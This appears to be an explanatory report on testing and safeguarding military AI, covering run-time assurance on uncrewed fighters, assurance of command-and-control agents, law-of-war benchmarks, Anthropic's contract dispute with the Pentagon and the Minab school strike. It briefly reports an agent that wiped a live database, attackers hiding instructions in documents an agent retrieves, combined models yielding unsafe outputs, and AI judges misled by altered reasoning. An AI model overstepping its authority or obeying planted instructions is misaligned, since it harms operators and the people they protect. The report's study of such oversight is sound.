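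The Air Force is also buying uncrewed fighters, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly with crewed ones. Kendall had said that ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with them. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reports that one type, the YFQ-44A, first flew in October 2025 under what its maker, Anduril, called semi-autonomous control. In mid-2026 it fired its first missile, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that before that shot, the aircraft carried inert weapons so that engineers could check its handling, and testers then checked in a simulated environment that it carried out operators' commands precisely.

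A person still authorises each shot. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) quotes the Air Force's promise that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons". Once an operator gives permission, the aircraft carries out the engagement within limits the operator has set, according to Air Data News' *US Air Force fires missile from YFQ-44A drone for first time*. If the operator also picks the individual target, the weapon would be semi-autonomous under the US directive and not need senior review.

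Tests with crewed aircraft came next. By October an F-22 had directed a YFQ-44A in flight, according to Singsit's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (2026). Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026) reported that the second type, the YFQ-42A, had fired its first missile by 30 November. The Air Force had awarded production contracts for both types before either fired a missile. It can still delay fielding or change the software if later tests go badly, but it has more to lose by doing so. Australia's MQ-28A had already gone further in one respect by destroying a real flying target in December 2025, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* (2025).

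### How run-time assurance works

An uncrewed fighter has no safety pilot aboard. Run-time assurance gives part of that job to software: a simple, trusted component watches a complex controller and takes over when it is about to cross a safety limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the usual design. Many times a second, it goes through these steps:

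1. The untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor measures the aircraft's position and motion, and predicts what would happen if the aircraft obeyed the command and the backup then took over.
3. It compares that predicted path with the safety boundary.
4. If the path stays inside the boundary, the switching rule lets the command through. Otherwise it gives control to the backup.
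5. The trusted backup flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have checked thoroughly, and returns control once the danger has passed.

The backup has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can't brake in time.

Suppose an AI-controlled drone must stay above 1,000 metres. It is flying at 200 metres per second (720 km/h) in a 30-degree dive, so it loses 100 metres of height each second. The backup needs one second to take effect. It then pulls the drone up, cutting the descent rate by 25 metres per second every second, so the drone levels off four seconds later. The drone loses 100 metres during the delay and, at an average of 50 metres per second, another 200 during the pull-up. The backup must therefore take over at 1,300 metres or higher.

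For a descent rate *v*, a delay *d* and a pull-up that reduces the descent rate by *a* each second, the height lost is *vd* + *v*²/2*a*. The boundary moves with the descent rate:

| Descent rate | Recovery time | Height lost | Lowest safe takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 3 seconds | 100 m | 1,100 m |
| 100 m/s | 5 seconds | 300 m | 1,300 m |
| 150 m/s | 7 seconds | 600 m | 1,600 m |

A monitor that always switched at 1,100 metres would be adequate for the gentlest of these dives, but in the second dive the drone would sink to 800 metres. Engineers would also add a margin of perhaps 50 metres for small errors, but that might not be enough if their model of the aircraft was wrong. For example, if heavy missiles cut the pull-up from 25 to 15, a drone that began its recovery at 1,350 metres would sink to about 917 metres.

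This design suits software that changes often, because the safety mechanism doesn't depend on how the main controller works and engineers don't have to verify it again each time they retrain that controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a case study with groups of F-16s in which the design prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers using run-time assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

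### The record of automatic ground-collision avoidance

The strongest evidence for run-time assurance comes from aircraft with human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) went into service on American F-16s in 2014. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

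In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, supervising from another aircraft, told him three times over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and levelled the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had seen the danger but could not fly the student's aircraft.

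The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The laboratory and Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, so neither is neutral. Still, each save is a specific flight, and some were recorded. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain is harder to check, because a list of successes leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

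The system's designers made doing no harm its first priority, not interfering its second, and preventing collisions its third. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that the system should wait until a crash was less than 1.5 seconds from becoming unavoidable. A larger margin would have been safer in theory, but it could have led pilots to disable the system.

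### A pilot tries to break the limits

An AI agent that gains an advantage by flying low might push against the altitude limit throughout a fight, whereas an unconscious pilot isn't trying to defeat the safety system. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of that kind of pressure on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot acting as the difficult controller. Over five flights and 14 tests, the pilot tried to break through an altitude floor and ceiling, cross a geofence (a boundary on the map) and exceed g-force limits.

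Their software blends commands instead of switching abruptly:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

Here λ = e^(−βh), where *h* is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have during the backup manoeuvre if it began the manoeuvre now, and β sets how sharply the software intervenes. With β at 0.01 per metre, for example, the backup supplies about 5% of the command at a margin of 300 metres, half at 70 metres, and all of it at zero. The backup was a level 180-degree turn that would take the aircraft away from the geofence without changing its height.

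The software kept the aircraft within the altitude limits and the geofence in every test, even when the pilot rolled hard towards the forbidden area. The aircraft did exceed its g-force limits by fractions of a g, because its controls responded in a more complicated way than in the model. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. In some tests it lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the wing's angle to the airflow. The experiment is good evidence that the method works on a real fighter even when a pilot deliberately pushes against the limits, though an AI agent might find weaknesses that a human pilot would not.

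Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. A system that deals with one danger at a time may save the aircraft by flying it across the geofence. Crossing may be fine on a test range, but it could start a crisis if the geofence marks another country's border.

### Limits that software can and cannot enforce

Software can enforce a limit in this way only if it can measure the relevant quantity, predict how it will change and carry out a safe backup action. Several useful limits on weapons meet these conditions.

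| Limit | What the system must measure | Backup action | A way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum altitude | Height and descent rate | Level off | The aircraft is heavier than the model assumes |
| Permitted area | Position, speed and heading | Turn back | An enemy sends false navigation signals |
| Maximum duration | Time since launch | Stop attacking and return | Civilians arrive before the time runs out |
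| Fuel reserve | Fuel left and distance to base | Return early | The headwind is stronger than forecast |
| No attacks on civilians | Whether each person is a civilian | Hold fire | No sensor can measure this |

The last limit has the easiest backup action, since a weapon can simply not fire, but it is hard to determine when it should hold fire. Whether someone is a civilian depends on their role and conduct, and a fighter who surrenders gains protection from attack without changing clothes. A second AI model that checks the first one's judgement might catch some errors. But if both models learned from similar pictures, they could make the same mistake, much as one Patriot battery appeared to confirm another's error in 2003. The second model would also need as much testing as the first, which defeats the purpose of a simple monitor.

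The rules tested on the X-62A have the same gap. An agent can respect a weapons zone and have a clear line of fire while aiming at a friendly aircraft. Limits on area and duration, which the Geneva draft rules also use, can still protect civilians indirectly by keeping a weapon away from places where people are likely to be, but someone must first identify those places and keep the information up to date.

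### Testing throughout a weapon's life

In *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, Jovana Davidovic and Milton Regan propose a broader approach that combines such limits with testing before and after fielding. They start from the ethics of preparing for war. They argue that a state that may have to fight has a duty to prepare in ways that make unjust wars and unjust killing less likely, and that fielding a poorly tested AI weapon breaches that duty.

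Davidovic and Regan propose an approach they call modular, in which testing continues from design until retirement and clear rules set out which changes require which tests. An army that retrained its tank-hunting drone might have to repeat the recognition tests but not the warhead tests. Moving the drone from open country to a town could require new tests even if the software stayed the same. Because weapons often combine several algorithms, and people with different training use them, Davidovic and Regan also want tests of the whole combination.

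The tests should define the weapon's operating envelope, and fielding should then be gradual. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a shorter journal version of their argument, borrows a comparison with junior doctors, who do riskier work unsupervised only as they gain experience. An army could also field some of a weapon's functions while still testing the rest.

For the tank-hunting drone, the first stage might be shadow testing, in which the software records what it would attack but cannot fire. Analysts would compare its choices with what the vehicles turned out to be. Next, the army could let the drone attack with an operator's approval for each target, and later without approval in a small, empty area. Each stage would provide useful but incomplete evidence about the next. For example, the enemy has little reason to try to fool a drone that never fires.

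Davidovic and Regan would also compare the weapon with the alternatives, including people and simpler machines. This comparison could favour AI, since a drone may make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. It could also lead an army to reject software that performs well but no better than its existing method.

### When the enemy chooses the conditions

An operating envelope describes the conditions that testers examined, but an enemy has good reason to create different ones. The enemy can cover tanks with tyres, jam navigation signals or learn from past attacks which conditions make a weapon perform badly. Davidovic and Regan acknowledge much of this problem and add that operators may struggle to tell when a system is outside the conditions it was trained for.

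Part of their answer is to keep testing after fielding, so that engineers notice new tricks and commanders restrict the conditions in which the system may operate. This helps more against the second attack than the first. It also depends on someone discovering the error, which is easier when a drone misses a tank than when it hits a farm truck and nobody visits the site.

Run-time assurance works better for enforcing physical limits. If an enemy fools the main controller into ordering a dive, the monitor will still stop the drone at its minimum altitude, regardless of why the controller gave the order. To defeat the monitor, the enemy would have to corrupt its measurements or damage the aircraft. This protection doesn't extend to choosing targets, where the same disguise could fool both the controller and any AI model that checks the controller's decisions.

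Designers can also make a weapon fail "gracefully", as Davidovic and Regan put it. A drone that receives conflicting navigation signals or encounters vehicles unlike any in its training data could hold fire and return to base. That would protect civilians whenever the drone detected the problem, but it would also give the enemy an easy defence, because a few strange-looking vehicles might send a whole group of drones home. Commanders who lost battles that way would want to relax the rule, as pilots might have switched off an oversensitive Auto GCAS. Each time they relaxed it, the drones would attack in more untested conditions.

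## Testing AI agents for military command

A monitor can keep an aircraft above 1,000 metres because height is easy to measure. Much of the newest military AI is used in headquarters to read reports, query databases and draft plans, and engineers have few easily measured quantities to check in this work. These systems are AI agents, which are language models with tools, memory and a control loop that lets them pursue a goal through many steps without an instruction for each one. Armed forces want to use them for command and control, the work of directing forces towards a mission.

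### Agent Network and its promised tests

On 25 June 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department, launched Agent Network. The project's AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. MeriTalk lists operational planning and predictive targeting among the project's uses. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The main contractors are Palantir, whose software also underpins the Maven targeting system, and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents.

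The department says that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own and that commanders make every decision. That makes Agent Network a decision-support system, so it probably doesn't need the senior approval that the United States requires for some autonomous weapons, which makes testing more important. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, along with "aggressive timelines". In its announcement, it did not give a pass mark or number of trials, or name who would judge the results. The year before, the Pentagon had ordered its independent test office cut by about half.

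Around the launch, a defence intelligence official from outside the programme said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). In September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported his remarks and another official's statement that the number of Maven users had doubled to more than 100,000 since January. The article doesn't mention Agent Network or any test of it, but the figures give an idea of how much work such agents might feed into.

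### Claims, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured way to justify confidence in a system. It consists of a claim about the system, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument for why the evidence supports it. Suppose an army wants software that plans routes for supply convoys:

- **Claim.** The software will not send a tank transporter over a bridge too weak to carry it.
- **Evidence.** It never did so in 1,000 test routes. By the arithmetic used for Patriot, that rules out failure rates above about 0.3%.
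- **Argument.** The tests used the same software, the same bridge database and the same kinds of bridges as the army will use in the field.

Now suppose the software is an agent that looks for its own data. In the field it finds an ally's database that gives bridge weight limits in short tons. It reads a limit of 70 short tons (about 63.5 tonnes) as 70 tonnes and sends a 68-tonne load across the bridge. The army made the right claim and the 1,000 test results are still true, but the argument linking the results to the claim has failed because the agent no longer uses the database from the tests.

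Richard, Frase and colleagues think this link is the weak point in testing agents (*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, 2026). An official who checks only that the agent was tested and passed would not notice if the link had broken.

### What existing tests take for granted

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from the US, British and NATO militaries and the bodies that advise them. They extracted 240 testing practices, counting only those described in enough detail to identify what testers examine, at which stage and against which criterion. They then identified what each practice presupposes about the system under test, keeping only assumptions that a document stated or directly implied. They also interviewed about a dozen experts.

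They found eight assumptions, and argue that agents weaken all of them.

| What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes that testers can sample | It devises new actions as it works, and its route to an answer can be dangerous even if the answer looks fine |
| Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses which sources to consult |
| The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | It can gain tools, databases or helper agents after approval |
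| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between trials |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents send one another free text that nobody specified in advance |
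| A person can supervise the system | It is hard to understand, changes over time and can leave little time to intervene |

Testers cannot try every input, so they group inputs that should produce the same kind of behaviour and try one from each group. Richard and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an agent that recommends how to allocate units. The agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester might group them together and try only the harmless one.

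An agent that picks its own sources also makes test results harder to interpret. If it consults different sensors in bad weather and performs worse, testers cannot easily tell whether the weather or the choice of sensors was the cause. An enemy can exploit the same freedom by hiding instructions in a document that the agent is likely to retrieve. The agent may obey them, and checking the document's format will not detect them.

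Small error rates add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and a 50-step task about 61% of the time. But an early mistake can make later ones more likely, or a later step can correct it, so testers cannot calculate the real figure from tests of single steps and have to run the whole task many times. Even after such testing, two headquarters that give the same agent the same problem may receive different plans without either having made an error.

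Dividing a task among AI agents can create faults that appear only when their work is combined. In another of the paper's scenarios, one agent plans supplies, one plans strikes and one plans intelligence collection, while a fourth merges their work. Each plan may be sound on its own, but the plans may assume different positions and timings for the same forces. Staff officers who once coordinated such plans by talking to one another might have noticed the mismatch.

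### From a passed test to a failed inference

In one of the command scenarios, an agent maintains a naval task group's shared picture of the ships and aircraft around it. The agent queries radars, aircraft, submarines' acoustic sensors and allied reports. It keeps what it has learned when one watch of officers relieves another, so the new watch starts with an up-to-date picture.

Suppose, with invented details, that the navy tests the agent before it has built up any memory, and approves it after it labels 990 of 1,000 contacts correctly. At sea on Monday, the agent loses track of a small vessel and infers from its last known course that it is a fishing boat. It stores this guess alongside its real observations. On Tuesday, a relieving officer sees a fishing boat on the screen and cannot tell that the label is a guess. The agent also decides where the gaps in the picture are, so it may stop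 asking sensors to look there and miss the evidence that would correct it. By Friday, its memory holds hundreds of such guesses.

The software hasn't changed, so the navy's records still show the version that passed, and no rule requires a new test. The agent was 99% accurate on the day of the test, but it may no longer be by Friday, because no test covered a week of accumulated memory.

The navy could erase the agent's memory at every change of watch, but it would lose the continuity it bought the agent for. It could also require the agent to label each item in memory as an observation or an inference and record its source. Richard and colleagues describe a further option, in which engineers keep a frozen copy of the approved system and replay a sample of live inputs through it. If the copy and the agent at sea disagree, the agent's memory may have changed its behaviour. The comparison doesn't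 show which is right, because the frozen copy also lacks everything useful the agent has learned.

### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that documented methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command". They assess ten narrower claims and think such claims could be supported if the methods for testing them mature.

| Claim to support | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
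|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy in one stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from that role, as developers do for self-driving cars | War is harder to describe in advance than roads, and an enemy can change the conditions |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks acceptable | Review of each step the agent took | Open-ended reasoning often has no agreed right answer |
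| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before the agent takes them | Formal rules applied whenever the agent calls a tool | A commander's goal is vaguer than a rule |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Many repeated runs, then monitoring in service | Good average results can hide severe instability |
| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replayed runs and deliberate changes to memory | Logs show what the agent used, not what caused the change |
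| Corrections reach every part of the system in time | Tracing and repair of everything derived from a wrong belief | Harm can spread before every copy is correct |
| Confidence in the parts also holds for the whole | Tests and simulated attacks on the complete assembly | There are too many possible arrangements to test |
| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Standard formats for handing over tasks are still new |
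| Testers can trace a failure to its origin and see how errors spread | Planted faults | Checks catch malformed messages more easily than plausible but false ones |
| Testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the assembly | Monitoring of coordination and tool use | Nobody has validated the thresholds for raising an alarm |

The first of these claims amounts to giving an agent an operating envelope, and the third resembles run-time assurance. Software could, for example, stop an agent from sending a unit any order that an officer has not authorised, which would be useful protection against an agent that exceeds its authority. Illia Pashkov, who founded the company SINT Labs, told Defense One about a firm whose agent wiped a live database. A rule against unauthorised deletion could have prevented that accident. But software can check whether an officer authorised an order far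 more easily than it can check whether the order was wise.

Reviewing every step takes a lot of work, so some developers use a second language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues cite an expert-annotated benchmark on which no AI judge did well across all types of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. A plausible explanation can evidently mislead an AI judge, and it might mislead a tired officer too. Richard and colleagues recommend using such judges to explore and sort results, not to certify a system.

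Experimental evidence also indicates that language models that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. When researchers attacked two models separately, each complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests. By combining the models, they obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time. The experiment was adversarial and did not simulate a command post, but it shows that certifying each agent separately isn't sufficient.

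Some evidence about an agent can come only from using it, so Richard and colleagues want approval to be an ongoing decision. The authority that fields an agent would set conditions for the approval to expire and name someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the naval agent, approval might expire after a month, or once the agent disagreed with its frozen copy more often than an agreed limit. This would fill a gap in rules that require new tests only when engineers alter the software.

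Richard and colleagues inferred the problems they describe from public documents and the known properties of agents, and did not test any agents themselves. Because they relied on public documents, classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They chose their interviewees through personal connections, and many of the methods they suggest have not been tried in military command.

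Another objection is that human staff officers break most of the same assumptions. They remember things, choose their own sources, misread their commander's intent and give different answers on different days, yet armies assess them through exercises and rely on them. This is a fair reason not to demand more certainty from software than from people. But armies have long experience of how officers fail, and each headquarters has different officers. If a hundred headquarters use agents built on the same model, one flaw can affect them all at once.

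### The missing evidence on human supervision

Richard and colleagues identify human supervision as a problem but do not assess it, and none of the ten claims covers whether an officer can control an agent. They explain that testing supervision requires experiments on people, which their collection of testing practices did not include, and a stable measure of the agent's performance, because judging whether an officer trusts an agent too much depends on knowing how reliable the agent is.

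Human supervision might fail when an AI agent reallocates units continuously. Officers must check proposals as fast as the agent produces them, so they have the least time for each one when the fighting is most intense. Their approval rate is of little use for detecting this problem, because it rises both when the agent becomes more reliable and when officers approve proposals out of habit.

The share of proposals that officers approve doesn't show whether they catch the bad ones. If an agent makes 100 proposals, two of them bad, and the officers approve 98, they may have rejected both bad proposals, or they may have rejected two good ones and approved both bad ones. Richard and colleagues recommend recording which proposals officers reject and why. In exercises, testers could also insert proposals they know are wrong and count how many the officers catch.

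This is the paper's largest gap, and it concerns the safeguard Agent Network depends on most. The department's main assurance is that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Without evidence of how well they exercise that control, outsiders can conclude from the assurance only that a person will be present.

### What written scenarios can measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or scenarios for scoring AI models. In *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) supports building benchmarks around the law of war. He imagines a model that recommends striking a command post near a school or clinic. Testers would check whether it can suggest less harmful options, such as a smaller munition or a different angle of attack, and whether it advises against the strike when civilian harm would be excessive. Callahan also wants teams to try to trick models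 into breaking the law, and he wants testing to continue throughout a system's life. He works for Scale AI, which sells AI model testing, so his employer would benefit if the Pentagon took his advice.

Callahan's main evidence is the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark, which Scale AI developed with the think tank CSIS. Researchers gave prominent language models national security scenarios written by experts and compared the actions the models recommended. By his account, the models had distinct and often escalatory biases, which varied with context and country. They were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India.

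Written scenarios are a good way to find patterns such as a model giving different advice about different countries. If testers change only the country's name and ask the same question many times, they can attribute a consistent difference in the advice to the name. A planner who asks a model about one crisis at a time would probably never notice the difference. Testers can also run the same scenarios on several models before choosing one, or on a new version before replacing an old one.

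The pattern is harder to interpret. The models might be too aggressive when advising Washington, too cautious with Beijing, or both. They might also be responding to real differences in the countries' power and alliances. To tell which, testers need an independent standard of good advice, but foreign policy experts often disagree about what good advice is. The law of war provides a clearer standard in extreme cases, but its rule of proportionality leaves much to judgement.

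Models with the same overall score can also behave very differently. If a model recommends escalation in 60% of its answers, it might do so every time in 60 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 40, in which case planners could learn which situations to avoid. Or it might recommend escalation 60% of the time in every scenario, so that the advice a commander gets would depend on chance. Testers can tell these two cases apart only by repeating each scenario.

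Even a careful benchmark leaves out much of what happens in war. The scenario supplies the facts, but an agent at a headquarters has to gather them from sources that may be wrong or planted by an enemy. The test usually ends once the model answers, whereas in war the enemy reacts and the next decision depends on the last. Testing the model alone also doesn't show whether officers would accept, change or ignore its advice. Results go out of date when developers replace the models, as they have since Callahan wrote in October 2025.

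A bad result on a written test is more informative than a good one. If a model recommends unlawful attacks even when the test gives it every relevant fact, commanders have reason not to use it to advise on attacks. But if its advice is lawful, they still don't know how an agent built on the model would behave after a week of partial reports.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

Suppliers can add a safeguard by restricting what customers may do with a model. Anthropic tried this in its contracts for the US military's use of its model Claude, which Maven reportedly used at the time. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The ban on autonomous warfare went further than US policy, which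 doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons.

These bans conflicted with Defense Secretary Hegseth's order that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use". On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on the 26th. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Officials made two main arguments, one about authority and one about reliability. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a post by Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, which said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". On reliability, Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out that Anthropic could alter the model and its built-in restrictions. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's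 use in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael took this as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it.

Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. It argued that the government was violating its right to free speech by retaliating for its public stance on AI, and was misusing a security law to blacklist the company.

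The courts have split, partly because the government used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under the narrower law. She called the government's record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her ruling still lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude, as Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains. It bars the government from extending a contract dispute into a wider punishment, such as forbidding defence contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

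On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old ones forever. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had aimed the law at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and being labelled a threat.

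Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive.

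### Whether a contract term can work as a safeguard

Unlike lawyers and commanders, a supplier knows how it trained the model and may know where the model fails, so its ban on certain uses could work like a manufacturer's load limit on a crane. The ban also applies from the first day of the contract, while treaties and laws take years to negotiate.

Enforcing the ban is much harder. Military operations are secret, and Anthropic supplied some of its software through a contractor, so it could easily miss a breach. If it did discover one, it could complain, sue or end the contract, but probably not before the operation was over. Without a faster way to enforce the ban, Anthropic depends on the military's good faith. It could train the model to refuse forbidden tasks or keep the power to switch it off, but such controls make commanders worry that the software will fail in the middle of a battle,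 which gives the military a reason to buy from someone else.

The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing on the limits in advance. The supplier would build them into a fixed version of the model, the military would test that version and run it on its own computers, and neither could change it alone. Commanders would then know before a battle what the model would refuse to do. Judging by the appeals court's reasoning, however, the arrangement would last only until the military wanted a newer model. The two sides would then have to negotiate and test again.

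Competition weakens the term further. Michael said in September that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon now uses models from several companies. Anthropic's refusal kept its own product out of uses it objected to, but the military could still use another company's model for them. A restriction would be more effective if every leading supplier insisted on it, but the appeals court's ruling makes that less likely because suppliers now risk more by refusing. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026), an industry association's response, warns that the ruling also leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

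Another objection to relying on companies is that their executives might set the limits badly or relax them for a profitable contract, and voters cannot remove those executives as they can remove a government that misuses AI. Congress could write the same limits into law, where they would bind every supplier and outlast any one contract.

The change of suppliers also affects testing. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. These impressions don't show whether the system's advice is as accurate as before. Using several suppliers makes it less likely that one flaw will affect every headquarters, which is why Richard and colleagues recommend it, but it also multiplies the combinations to test. If each of four cooperating agents can run on any of three models, there are 81 combinations. Ruling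 out a failure rate above 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure for each combination, or about 24,000 in all, and testers would have to repeat many of them whenever a supplier released a new version.

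## AI-assisted targeting and the school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American planners had been choosing targets with the Maven Smart System. The system still ran partly on Claude, although President Trump had ordered an end to Claude's use the day before. Officials and critics disagree about whether the software contributed to the strike. US procedure requires people to vet and approve every target, but this requirement did not prevent the strike on the school.

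### From sensor data to an approved strike

The targeting process begins years before a war. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the Pentagon with military intelligence, keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Each entry has an identifying number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack on Iran. The newspaper's sources, all anonymous, described a process that was supposed to run roughly like this:

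1. Maven combined surveillance, sensor and logistics data with other intelligence and displayed the results on a dashboard.
2. It produced suggested targets with precise coordinates and ranked them by importance.
3. Analysts vetted each target, and legal advisers reviewed it.
4. A commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approved the strike.
5. Afterwards, AI tools helped to evaluate the result.

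Maven reportedly also helped planners select munitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. That distinction may matter little in practice, since a point of interest becomes a target once analysts accept it.

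In November 2026, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, they had hit 5,500 targets, an average of about 460 a day. Planners had prepared many of the targets in advance, so officers did not necessarily have only 86 seconds to consider each one. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if the Minab site had not already been on a list.

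### What is known about the strike

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the base from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. The school also had a website, which The Business Standard describes in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

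Physical evidence suggests that the United States carried out the strike. Eight munitions experts told the Washington Post that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and no other country in this war is known to use Tomahawks. Later satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. In September, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school itself was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

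Reports citing Iranian state media give death tolls from 168 to 182. The UN mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes. Of those deaths, 22 were in the city of Lamerd, which leaves about 156 in Minab.

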